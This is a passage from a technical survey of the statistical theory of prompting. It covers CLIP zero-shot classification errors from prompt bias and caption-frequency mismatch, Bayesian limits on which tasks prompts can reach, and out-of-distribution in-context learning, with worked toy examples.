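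Later work has mostly extended the analysis of pre-training. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) applies the idea of approximate sufficiency to other contrastive losses. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove that as the contrastive loss approaches its minimum, the model's ranking of captions for an image approaches the best possible ranking. Their error bounds also improve as training compares each pair with more mismatched captions, whereas earlier bounds got worse, contrary to experience with CLIP. However, they judge a model by how it ranks captions, not by how well it predicts labels.

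### What carries over to language models

Mehta and Harchaoui caution that "prompting" means something different here than in prompt engineering for large language models. A CLIP user writes the prompts once, and they define the classifier applied to every image. The prompts never change what the model infers from an image. A language model's prompt is the input, so rewording it changes the context from which the model predicts.

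However, the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on images, and it can cover some uses of language models. Let $X$ be a film review followed by the words "Overall, the film was", let $Z$ be the next word, and let $Y$ be the reviewer's star rating, good or bad. The model supplies the probabilities of the next word, and the user decides which words count as good. There is prompt bias if the user counts "fine" as good but most reviewers who write it gave a bad rating. There is residual dependence if the review reveals more about the rating than the next word does. Further pre-training on the same text would not remove either problem.

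Theorem 1 is much less informative about prompts with worked examples, which change $X$ itself, often into a context that rarely occurs in training text. The theorem assumes that the distribution of $Z$ given $X$ is known and is the same in pre-training and evaluation. For such contexts, the model may have learned this distribution badly or, if the context has zero probability, there may be nothing to learn.

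## What goes wrong when the user cannot sample the pre-training captions

A typical CLIP user can't compute the indirect predictor $\eta_\rho$ directly from its definition, which averages $g_\rho$, the label that the prompts attach to each caption, over the captions an image might have had in pre-training. The user has a trained scoring function and some prompts, but not those captions or their frequencies. Mehta and Harchaoui give a second formula for $\eta_\rho$ that needs little beyond the scoring function and prompts, but it still depends on how common each caption was in pre-training, and leaving that out can change the answer.

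### Averaging over the user's own prompts

The second formula uses the information density, which compares how often an image and a caption occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$R(x,z)=\frac{Q(x,z)}{Q(x)\,Q(z)}=\frac{Q(z\mid x)}{Q(z)}.$$

A value of 2 means that the caption is twice as common for this image as for images in general.

Contrastive training learns this quantity. When CLIP has to pick out the true caption of $x$ from a list of $K$ captions, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $z_i$ is the right one as

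$$\frac{R(x,z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}R(x,z_j)}.$$

CLIP's loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these. The exponential of an ideal score is therefore proportional to $R$, as *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) shows for both halves of the loss. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states the same result in terms of $\log R$, the pointwise mutual information. It also proves that, under some conditions, a linear classifier can achieve nearly the lowest possible error if the score is ideal. But a user without labeled images still has to choose that classifier's weights.

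Multiplying $R(x,z)$ by $Q(z)$ gives back $Q(z\mid x)$, so

$$\eta_\rho(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Q_Z}\big[g_\rho(Z)\,R(x,Z)\big].$$

This is an average over all pre-training captions, whatever image they belonged to. The user can't sample from $Q_Z$ either, but can average over $M$ prompts instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[r(Y)R(x,Z)\big]\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}r(y_j)\,R(x,z_j).$$

Call this the density route. To see what it omits, note that $g_\rho(z)$ is the average of $r(Y)$ over the prompts with caption $z$, so $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(Y)R(x,Z)]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_Z}[g_\rho(Z)R(x,Z)]$. Adding and subtracting this in the formula for $\eta_\rho$ gives

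$$\eta_\rho(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[r(Y)R(x,Z)\big]+\int g_\rho(z)\,R(x,z)\,\big(dQ_Z(z)-d\rho_Z(z)\big).$$

The integral is the error due to marginal mismatch. It doesn't depend on the number of prompts or on any estimate of $R$, so it remains even with infinitely many prompts and a perfect model. It is zero for every image if the user's captions have the same distribution as the pre-training captions. CLIP's rule has no counterpart to this term, so the last section could link $\eta_\rho$ to an inner-product rule only when the two caption distributions were nearly equal.

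### The toy world with equally common captions

In the toy world of the last section, caption $a$ ("an animal in the snow") made up 80% of the pre-training captions and $b$ ("an animal howling") made up 20%. The photograph $x$ would get them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so

$$R(x,a)=\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.75,\qquad R(x,b)=\frac{0.4}{0.2}=2.$$

Suppose the user writes 100 prompts, 50 with each caption, and gets the labels right. Of the snow captions, 10 go with wolves and 40 with dogs. Of the howling captions, 45 go with wolves and 5 with dogs. Then $g_\rho=(0.2,0.9)$, there is no prompt bias, and the indirect predictor is still 0.48, which makes $x$ a dog. But the density route gives these scores:

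$$\text{wolf: }\frac{10\times0.75+45\times2}{100}=0.975,\qquad \text{dog: }\frac{40\times0.75+5\times2}{100}=0.4.$$

The answer flips to wolf. The omitted integral is $0.3\times0.2\times0.75-0.3\times0.9\times2=-0.495$, exactly the difference between 0.48 and 0.975.

The howling captions cause the mistake. $R$ divides by $Q(z)$, so $R(x,b)$ is high partly because $b$ is rare in pre-training. If $b$ were equally rare among the prompts, the two effects would cancel. But the user writes $b$ 2.5 times as often as it occurred in pre-training, so it counts 2.5 times too much.

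The two scores add up to 1.375, so they can't be probabilities. Dividing each by the total gives 0.71 for wolf and 0.29 for dog, but this doesn't change which score is larger, and 0.71 still isn't the right probability for wolf. It would be if the two captions were equally common in pre-training and each still appeared with the same mix of images.

Multiplying each class's average score by the true class frequency, as Oko and colleagues do, isn't enough either. It gives 0.60 for wolf and 0.59 for dog, because the mix of captions within each class is wrong too.

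To restore the correct answer, the user has to weight each prompt by $dQ_Z/d\rho_Z$, the frequency of its caption in pre-training divided by its frequency among the prompts. The weights are 1.6 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$:

$$\text{wolf: }\frac{1.6\times7.5+0.4\times90}{100}=0.48,\qquad \text{dog: }\frac{1.6\times30+0.4\times10}{100}=0.52.$$

These weights require $Q_Z$, which the user doesn't have.

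### Two errors under one name

Mehta and Harchaoui call marginal mismatch "another instance of prompt bias" in their appendix, and in loose usage the term covers both errors. They have different causes, however. Prompt bias concerns which labels go with a caption, and it changes $\eta_\rho$ itself. Marginal mismatch concerns how often each caption appears, and it leaves $\eta_\rho$ unchanged. In the toy world, one can occur without the other:

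| Labels given captions | Captions in prompts | Prompt bias | Chi-squared mismatch | Indirect predictor | Density route, wolf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Too many wolves for $a$ | 80% and 20% | 0.008 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Correct | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.48 | 0.975 |
| Too many wolves for $a$ | 50% and 50% | 0.008 | 0.5625 | 0.54 | 1.01 |

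The chi-squared column measures the mismatch as

$$\chi^2(\rho_Z\,\|\,Q_Z)=\frac{(0.5-0.8)^2}{0.8}+\frac{(0.5-0.2)^2}{0.2}=0.5625.$$

Drawing equally many captions for wolves and dogs can cause both errors. Even if the captions for each class are realistic, the user ends up with 72% snow captions instead of 80%, which is a small marginal mismatch in addition to the prompt bias of 0.013 from the last section.

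### Why a perfect density is not enough

Mehta and Harchaoui say that determining the conditional mean requires both $R$ and $Q_Z$. The toy world is too simple to show this, because someone who knew $R$ exactly could work out the missing frequencies. For any image, $R(x,z)$ has to average to 1 over the pre-training captions, because the probabilities $Q(z\mid x)$ add up to 1. With two captions, $0.75q+2(1-q)=1$ holds only for $q=0.8$.

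This can fail when there is a third caption. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of photograph. For the first kind, $R$ is 0.5, 1.5 and 1 for the captions $a$, $b$ and $c$, and for the second it is 1.5, 0.5 and 1. Caption $c$ might be "a picture from our trip", which fits every photograph equally well. The shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$ among all captions could then be 40%, 40% and 20%, or 10%, 10% and 80%, and both are consistent with $R$. If 20%, 90% and 10% of the animals with these captions are wolves, the indirect predictor for the first kind of photograph is 0.60 in the first case and about 0.23 in the second, so the correct answer changes from wolf to dog even though $R$ and the prompts' labels are the same.

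Each image gives one equation for $Q_Z$, so a large and varied set of images narrows down what $Q_Z$ can be. But there are far more possible captions than images, and a trained model only approximates $R$.

### Slower learning or a lasting bias

The convergence rates in the last section came from Mehta and Harchaoui's Theorem 2, which covers methods that estimate the two stages of $\eta_\rho$ separately (the conditional-mean route). Their Theorem 3 covers the density route. With high probability, its mean squared error over the pre-training images is at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

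$$N^{-\beta/(\beta+1)}+\frac{C}{M}+\chi^2(\rho_Z\,\|\,Q_Z).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pre-training examples, and $\beta\ge1$ measures the smoothness of $R$. The pre-training part falls at a rate between $N^{-1/2}$ and $N^{-1}$, just as in Theorem 2. (Half of the examples must be unpaired, so whoever trains the model needs samples from $Q_Z$ even though the user has none.)

The theorems differ more in the other terms. The density route only estimates averages from the prompts, so that part of its squared error falls as $1/M$. The conditional-mean route learns a whole function of the caption, and Theorem 2 guarantees at best a rate of $M^{-1/3}$. But the density route also has a penalty that more prompts do not reduce.

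If all constants are 1 and pre-training is perfect, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Prompts | Conditional-mean route | Density route, mismatch 0.05 | Density route, mismatch 0.5625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.56 |

With a mismatch of 0.05, the density route has the better guarantee up to about 8,000 prompts, but with the toy world's mismatch, its guarantee is worse for any number of prompts. The real constants are unknown, so the 8,000 figure is only an illustration.

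The chi-squared penalty comes from writing the omitted integral as an average over $Q_Z$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\Big(\int g_\rho R\,(dQ_Z-d\rho_Z)\Big)^2\le B_r^2\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_Z}\big[R(x,Z)^2\big]\;\chi^2(\rho_Z\,\|\,Q_Z).$$

For the photograph $x$, the average of $R^2$ is 1.25, so the bound is 0.70, while the actual squared error is 0.245. The theorem includes the factor of 1.25 in its constants, but this factor can be large when captions are specific. For example, it is 1,000 when there are 1,000 equally common kinds of image, each with its own caption.

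Theorem 2 has no such penalty because it makes a stronger assumption, that $g_\rho$ is smooth enough for the kernel method to represent. It also measures the error in a norm that limits the error at every caption. Together, these make the frequencies of the captions hardly matter. The strict norm is part of the reason the rate is slow. The mean squared error in $g_\rho$ over the user's own captions could fall as $M^{-1/2}$, but using that measure would give little control over captions the user seldom writes.

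Most CLIP users can't choose between the routes. The conditional-mean route needs a model that returns averages over captions, but CLIP returns only a score for a single image-caption pair.

### The ideal prompts

Prompting with captions of the user's own test images and their true labels amounts to sampling from $P_{Y,Z}$. Mehta and Harchaoui call this unbiased prompting because it has no prompt bias, but they point out that the ideal for the density route may instead be $P_{Y\mid Z}Q_Z$, which takes the labels from the user's test distribution and the caption frequencies from pre-training.

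The distinction matters when the test images differ from those in pre-training. Suppose a wildlife agency has so many photographs of howling animals that both captions are equally common among its images. People would still caption each photograph as before, so the correct value for $x$ is still 0.48. If the agency samples its prompts from its own captioned photographs, it will get the 100 prompts of the toy example, half of them about howling, and the density route will return 0.975. These prompts match the agency's photographs perfectly, including the 55% that show wolves, but the ideal prompts would contain only 20% howling captions and 34% wolves.

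Users rarely sample prompts in either way. They put each class name into a few fixed templates or ask a language model to write descriptions of each class. Neither method is designed to match the caption frequencies in pre-training. If the user has only two captions, each making up a millionth of the pre-training captions, the chi-squared divergence is about 500,000.

CLIP classifies well with such prompts, so its accuracy is far better than this bound suggests. The main reason is probably that Theorem 3 limits the error in a predicted value, whereas a classifier only needs the right class to score highest. If both captions are equally rare, $R$ inflates both scores by the same factor, and their ranking doesn't change.

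### Captions that only one side uses

Theorem 3 requires every caption the user might write to have positive probability in pre-training. If $Q(z)$ is zero for one of these captions, $R(x,z)$ is zero divided by zero and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. CLIP still returns a score, but the pre-training distribution doesn't determine it. Very rare captions cause a milder version of the problem. A caption that makes up 1% of the prompts and a millionth of the pre-training captions adds about 100 to the divergence.

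Such a caption does no harm to the exact indirect predictor. No image has it in pre-training, so $\eta_\rho$ gives it no weight.

The reverse case is a caption that is common in pre-training but missing from the prompts. A small divergence is no evidence that the prompts cover everything the images show. If the user writes only about snow, the chi-squared divergence is just 0.25, lower than for the 100 balanced prompts, but the prompts contain no information about howling animals, and $g_\rho(b)$ is undefined. Reweighting can't help, because there is no prompt to weight. A kernel method would fill in a value from the captions in the prompts, and the result would depend on how the kernel measures similarity between captions.

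### The missing marginal in language models

Users of language models meet a similar problem when they want to know how much one piece of text reveals about another. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information,

$$\log R(x,y)=\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y),$$

where $y$ is now a label or a response. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested whether language models can estimate it from prompts alone. In one of their datasets, people saw a word and gave the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94% answered "push", which accounts for 0.05% of the answers to all words. The pointwise mutual information is $\log(0.94/0.0005)\approx7.5$. A model that put the overall frequency at 0.5% would get 5.2, even with a perfect estimate for "shove".

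The model has no direct access to that overall frequency. It may have learned how common "push" is in English, but the formula uses how often "push" is the answer in this experiment. The user needs this marginal of their own data to do the division, whereas with CLIP the missing marginal is that of the pre-training data, and the user needs it to undo a division by $Q(z)$.

Asking the model to pick the right answer from a list only partly avoids the marginal. An ideal model would return the ratio that CLIP's training aims at, $R(x,y_i)$ divided by the sum of $R$ over the list. This ranks the answers on one list correctly but doesn't allow comparisons between lists, because the sum changes with the other candidates.

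Woodrow and Piech's method therefore estimates the two probabilities separately. For $P(y\mid x)$, it adds the option "other" to the list, so that the model can assign probability to answers that aren't there. For $P(y)$, it shows the model four example pairs and a few label names, but no frequencies. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4 on 500 pairs from each of three datasets, and measured the rank correlation between the estimates and values computed from human answers. Then they replaced the model's estimate of $P(y)$ with the true frequency:

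| Dataset | Possible labels | Model's marginal | True marginal | Ranking by true marginal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 10,469 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 28 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 3 | 0.78 | Almost unchanged | −0.03 |

The true marginal helps where some labels are much more common than others, but makes almost no difference on the last dataset, which has three labels. Woodrow and Piech conclude that the marginal is the main bottleneck on the first two datasets. The last column supports this, but it also shows that the language model contributed little on those datasets. The true frequencies alone do almost as well as the two combined on word associations, and better on emotions.

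The estimates of $P(y\mid x)$ also have errors that more sampling would not remove. Woodrow and Piech asked for these probabilities directly, ten times for each of 50 word pairs. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with one another but only about 0.43 with the human data.

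## Can every task be reached by some prompt?

In the Bayesian account, a prompt $s$ can only change how much weight each task from pre-training gets in the model's prediction $p(\cdot\mid s)$. A target distribution is reachable if some prompt $s$ brings $p(\cdot\mid s)$ as close to it as the user wants.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt can reach a target if it is a single task that the prior covers. A long enough sequence of ordinary tokens then concentrates the posterior on that task, and the model predicts almost as well as if it had known the task from the start. There may be no such prompt for a mixture of several tasks, or for a task outside the prior that calls for behavior unlike that of any task in it. For example, no prompt can teach a predictor trained only on coin flips that heads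 and tails alternate, because its predictions depend only on how many of each there were.

### Prompts for a coin

Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin flips, for which the exact Bayesian predictor is known. Each pre-training sequence came from a coin with its own probability of heads, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the exact predictor gives the next flip a probability of heads of

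$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

Suppose the target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of two heads and 11 tails leads to a prediction of exactly 0.2, but one more head would raise it to 0.25. A prompt of 199 heads and 799 tails also leads to 0.2, but this prediction is more stable, because another head would raise it only to 0.201.

Now suppose each target sequence comes from one of two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and each coin is equally likely. The prior covers both coins, but no prompt makes the predictor expect this pair:

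| Flips after the prompt | Ideal predictor for the two coins | Uniform prior, no prompt | Uniform prior, prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 8 heads and 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The balanced prompt makes the predictions worse because it is evidence for a fair coin rather than for two biased ones. If $\theta$ is a coin's probability of heads, a prompt with $h$ heads and $t$ tails multiplies the prior by $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$. This function has at most one peak, so no prompt can turn a uniform prior into a posterior with separate peaks at 0.2 and 0.8. More generally, the posterior can't have two separate peaks if the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood are both concave.

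Other priors allow mixtures. If pre-training had contained only coins with heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave the two equally likely. A prompt can even create a mixture. Suppose 1% of coins always land tails and the rest are fair. Seven tails in a row multiply the odds of an all-tails coin by 128, which raises its probability from 1% to 56%. But such a prompt is unusual, and Genewein and colleagues show that, on average, prompts drawn from the pre-training distribution reduce uncertainty about the task.

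The answer also depends on what counts as one task. Suppose each pre-training sequence consists of many blocks, and each block uses one of two coins that stay fixed for the whole sequence. A prompt with some blocks of mostly heads and others of mostly tails then identifies the two coins, and the model predicts that the next block will use one of them. The mixture is now a single task in a richer prior. Genewein and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a universal predictor, whose prior covers every computable distribution, can be prompted to approximate any of them. The prompts may have to be very long, and whether short ones would suffice is an open problem. A large language model's training data includes text about games of chance, so its prior may well include the two-coin game as a task, in which case the coin argument would not apply to it.

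### What soft prompts add

A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that the network receives in place of token embeddings. Gradient descent tunes these vectors on data from the target, and they need not match any real token. Genewein and colleagues compared soft prompts with ordinary ones on a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, both trained on the random coins. The prompts had six elements, and the tuning sequences had 50 flips.

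There are 64 ordinary prompts of six flips, but the exact predictor's output depends only on the number of heads, so they produce seven different first predictions, which range from 1/8 to 7/8 and don't include 0.2. On the single-coin target, even the best ordinary prompt left both networks short of the optimum, while a soft prompt reached it. The soft prompt also worked nearly as well on sequences of 200 flips.

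No prompt of either kind reached the optimum on the two-coin mixture, even when the soft prompt was lengthened to 25 vectors. Retraining all the weights did reach it, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weight matrices, also worked for the transformer.

The argument for the Bayesian limit doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because $p$ assigns no probability to vectors that aren't tokens, so the two-coin result shouldn't be read as confirming the limit for them. Soft prompts even worked on an untrained transformer, which has no pre-training distribution to condition on. They brought it close to the optimum for both random coins and the two-coin mixture, though its predictions quickly got worse after 50 flips. (They had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.) Soft prompts can therefore steer a network's activations in ways that have nothing to do with inferring a task. The pre-trained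 networks' failure on the mixture is an experimental finding about those networks, and it is unclear how far it generalizes.

### Why the best prompts are hard to guess

Even if a good prompt exists, the user has to find it. Li, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why is prompting hard?*, studied this with binary sequences and known pre-training distributions. They tried every prompt of up to 5, 10 or 15 tokens on the exact Bayesian predictor and several kinds of trained network, and scored each prompt by the log loss on the sequence that followed.

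In one experiment, half the pre-training coins landed heads 20% of the time and half 70%, and the target was the 70% coin. The best ten-token prompt was all heads, even though seven heads and three tails would match the target's frequencies. Each head multiplies the odds of the 70% coin by 3.5 and each tail multiplies them by 0.375, so ten heads give odds of about 276,000 to 1, compared with about 339 to 1 for seven heads and three tails. With a uniform prior over coin biases, however, ten heads would make the exact predictor expect 92% heads, and the best long prompts contain about 70% heads. The best prompt therefore depends on which alternatives it has to rule out, and users of language models seldom know what those are.

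Li and colleagues also tried a target outside the prior, a 60% coin, with the same two pre-training coins. A prompt can make the first prediction right by giving the 70% coin a probability of 0.8. But each later flip multiplies the odds of the 70% coin by about 1.4 on average (the geometric mean), so the prediction drifts toward 0.7 whatever the prompt was. The best prompt length rose and fell with no obvious pattern as the target sequences got longer, and the share of heads in the best prompts seemed unrelated to the 60% target.

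Exhaustive search was not always reliable either. In the 70% example, both ten-token prompts make the correct coin more than 99% probable, so their losses are almost equal. A worse prompt can easily have the lower loss on a finite sample of target sequences. For transformers with prompts of up to ten tokens, this happened often even with large samples.

Li and colleagues found that the common practice of prompting a model with samples of what you want is inefficient. In one test, the coin's bias flipped between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ every three, four or five tosses, and random samples from the target had to be three to eight times as long as the best prompt to achieve the same loss. In another test, the model played two slot machines with unknown payout rates. The pre-training data mixed players of different skill, so the prompt had to indicate that the model should play well.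 The model won less when prompted with demonstrations by the most skilled player than with the best prompts, or even with a handwritten prompt that kept choosing the machine that paid. Demonstrations had to be about four times as long as the best prompts to match them.

These are toy settings, and Li and colleagues don't make definite claims about language models from them. But Tong and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-235B. In their example, a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris could be about capitals or largest cities. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals. In their experiment, the model had to name a sport for each country. With eight examples, its accuracy was 60% when the examples fitted only one rule and 20% when they fitted several.

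### Functions that pre-training left out

If the Bayesian argument applied to real models, they could not use examples to learn a task outside the prior. The small GINC transformer did fail on unseen concepts, but other experiments gave conflicting results, partly because researchers use "new task" to mean different things.

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (ICLR 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues count a task as out-of-distribution only if its function belongs to a class that was absent from pre-training. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks, then tested each model on the other classes. With enough examples in the prompt, a model's error approached the error from fitting a function of its own training class to those examples. A transformer trained on linear functions thus fitted a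 linear function to quadratic data. Its error also peaked when there were as many examples as input coordinates, as it does in linear regression. Training on up to a million different linear functions did not help with quadratic ones.

Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three classes and tested it on four others. On each, it did about as well as the best of the single-class models. They call this a preference for the pre-training function with low test error, although the error in their theorem is the one on the prompt's own examples. The theorem concerns a mixture of linear tasks with prior weights $\pi$. After the prompt, the weights $\tilde\pi$ of two tasks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfy

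$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,e^{\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w}.$$

$\Psi_\mu$ favors the task whose usual inputs are closer to those in the prompt. Under mild conditions, $\Psi_w$ is nonnegative if $\alpha$ fits the labels at least as well as $\beta$. Bayes' rule behaves this way when no task in the prior produced the prompt. The posterior can't move to the true task, so it favors the task in the prior that best fits the prompt.

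Llama-3-8B, a model with publicly available weights, also did poorly on two unfamiliar tasks. In the first, the examples paired each word with its answer spelled backwards, such as "France" with "siraP", but the model more often reversed the query word itself and wrote "ecnarF". In the second, a random rule sorted words into ten classes, and accuracy stayed near the 10% expected by chance, even with about 1,000 examples. But the rule used 30 of the 4,096 numbers in each word's embedding, which have no obvious meaning in text. A small transformer solved a similar task it was trained on, but its embeddings had only 20 numbers. Llama's failure on the second task may therefore have causes other than the task's novelty.

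Success with meaningless labels, such as "foo" for positive reviews, is weak evidence that a model has learned a new task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models could do this by finding a similar example in the prompt and copying its label. They failed when judging similarity required a rule from outside pre-training.

### Tasks between the pre-training tasks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) uses a weaker definition. Suppose every pre-training label depends either on the first input coordinate alone or on the second alone. A rule that adds the two has probability zero under the prior, but it lies in the span of the pre-training tasks, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. With noisy labels, an exact Bayesian predictor could choose between the two kinds of rule or average them, but never add them.

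Their theorems cover a transformer with one layer of linear attention, trained on linear rules whose coefficient vectors lie in one of two perpendicular subspaces of dimension $r$. The test vectors come from a subspace at an angle $\theta$ to the first, tilted toward the second. For long prompts, the model's prediction on a query $x$ approaches

$$x^\top P\,w,$$

where $w$ is the true coefficient vector and $P$ projects onto the span of the training subspaces. Every test vector lies in that span, so $Pw=w$ and the error falls to the noise level at every angle. If training uses only the first subspace, $P$ removes part of $w$, and the error approaches $r\sin^2\theta$ plus the noise variance. With $r=5$, the excess is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, which is no better than always predicting zero.

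The guarantee requires long prompts. Without noise, it keeps the excess error below $\delta$ when the prompt has more than $(2r+1)(r/\delta-1)$ examples. This threshold is 539 for $r=5$ and $\delta=0.1$, whereas least squares would recover a noiseless rule in 20 coordinates from 20 examples.

The result is consistent with the argument about Bayesian predictors, because linear attention is too simple to be a Bayesian predictor. Its squared error is quadratic in $w$, so training depends on the task distribution only through its covariance. Tasks drawn from the two subspaces have the same covariance as tasks drawn from a single Gaussian over the whole span, under which the in-between tasks would be ordinary. Their absence from training therefore has no effect on the trained model.

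A six-layer GPT-2-style transformer isn't limited in this way, but in Kwon and colleagues' experiments it too had low error at every angle once prompts were long enough. A transformer trained on multiples of three separate cosine functions also handled combinations of them. Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning works on seemingly new tasks when those tasks lie in the span of the pre-training tasks.

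Two results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on both linear and quadratic functions. On sums of the two, which lie in the span of those classes, it did only about as well as the best single-class model. Kwon and colleagues point out that their own tasks come from one function space, not several classes, but this doesn't explain the difference.

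The other result comes from *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers on linear rules whose coefficient vectors lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction in ten dimensions. When the angle was about 120 degrees or more, the models handled vectors in every direction. On vectors nearly opposite the fixed direction, they beat the exact Bayesian predictor, which is confined to the region its prior covers. When the angle was smaller, the error rose outside the training region. Even a narrow cone of vectors spans all ten dimensions, so being in the span of the training vectors was not enough for these transformers to handle a new vector.

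### Reaching a task in several steps

A task that no single prompt can select may still be possible as a chain of familiar ones. Tong and colleagues consider a task made of $K$ steps, each of which pre-training covered. A separate program calls the model once per step, with $N$ examples of that step and the result of the previous one. The total error is then at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\big),$$

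which is their bound for a single task summed over the steps, with an approximation error $\varepsilon_k$ for each. Twenty steps with an error of 1% each could add up to 20%.

They tested this with seven-digit addition on a small Llama model they had trained further on six-digit addition. A plan that used six-digit addition and other familiar operations gave more stable predictions from step to step than one that required seven-digit additions. The second plan did worse than asking for the answer directly. However, the model had received extra training only on the operations in the first plan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plan. The theorem also assumes that someone supplies the plan and doesn't address how to find one.

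### What would settle the question for large models

Some authors use a much weaker definition of a new task than any of these. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) counts any coefficient vector that was not among the pre-training tasks as new. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. If coin biases are drawn from a uniform prior, they don't consider a bias that happened not to occur in training to be a substantially new task.

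| Source | What makes a task new | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *High-Dimensional Statistics* | It was not among the sampled pre-training tasks | Another slope | Counts as true in-context learning |
| Goddard and colleagues | It lies outside the range of pre-training tasks | The opposite direction | Reached if the range is wide enough |
| Kwon and colleagues | It has probability zero but lies in the span | A sum of two familiar rules | Reached with long prompts |
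| Tong and colleagues | It has prior probability zero but splits into familiar steps | Seven-digit addition | A chain of prompts can reach it |
| Wang and colleagues | It belongs to an unseen class of functions | A quadratic function after linear ones | The model fits the best familiar function |
| Genewein and colleagues | It needs behavior unlike any pre-training task | Alternating heads and tails | No prompt for an ideal predictor |

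Benchmarks have not yet settled whether some prompt can reach every task a large model might be given. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models with open weights had trouble using new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their internal representations encoded them, and that the best closed reasoning models were also unreliable. On *CL-bench* (2026), whose tasks require knowledge supplied in the prompt, the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models may do much better, but a high score could mean that pre-training had covered something similar, and a low score could mean only that the tasks are hard. As Tong and colleagues note, nobody can observe exactly which tasks a large model's pre-training covered.

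Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by training a large model on a known corpus from which they had removed a family of tasks and the simpler tasks that combine to produce it. They would then prompt the model with increasing numbers of examples of a removed task. The error should level off at that of the best-fitting covered task if prompting can only select among covered tasks, but keep falling toward the noise level if the model can learn the new one. To interpret a plateau, the researchers would also have to show that fine-tuning the same model on the task succeeds and that they had searched widely for better prompts, since natural prompts can be far from the best.

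## How the size of the mismatch affects the error

Even when pre-training covers a task, predictions on a prompt for that task can be worse than the training loss suggests. Xie and colleagues treated the mismatch as a threshold that the signal in each example must exceed. In later theorems, the error depends on the size of the mismatch. These theorems differ on whether more examples remove this effect, largely because they measure the mismatch in different ways.

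### Reweighting the approximation error

Let $e(s)$ be the model's approximation error on a prompt $s$, such as the KL divergence from $p(\cdot\mid s)$ to $M(\cdot\mid s)$. If no prompt is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in pre-training, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{prompt}}}[e(s)]=\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[e(s)\,\frac{p_{\text{prompt}}(s)}{p(s)}\Big]\le B\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[e(s)].$$

This change of measure works for any architecture, and the same step produced the factor for CLIP's test images. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose all of a user's prompts have a format that accounts for one in a billion pre-training contexts. Then $B$ is at least a billion, and an average training error of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 10 million on the average error on those prompts. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have an error of at most $\log 50{,}000\approx10.8$.

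Adding examples to the prompt doesn't improve this bound. The ratio for a prompt is an average of the ratios for its possible continuations, so the largest ratio stays the same or grows as the prompt gets longer.

### A different mix of tasks

Comparing whole prompts makes the mismatch look as large as possible. If the user's prompts have the same format as the training sequences and only the tasks differ, we only need to compare the prior over tasks, $\pi$, with the user's distribution over tasks, $\mu$. Ma, Wang and Samworth do this for regression in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, using the chi-squared divergence instead of the largest ratio. This divergence can be finite even when $B$ is infinite. For example, if $\pi$ is a standard normal distribution and $\mu$ is the same distribution shifted to mean 1, the ratio of their densities is unbounded,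 but $\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ is only $e-1\approx1.7$.

Suppose the true function values and the model's predictions all lie between $-R$ and $R$. Let $m(s)$ be the conditional mean under the prior, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's mean squared distance from it in pre-training. Then

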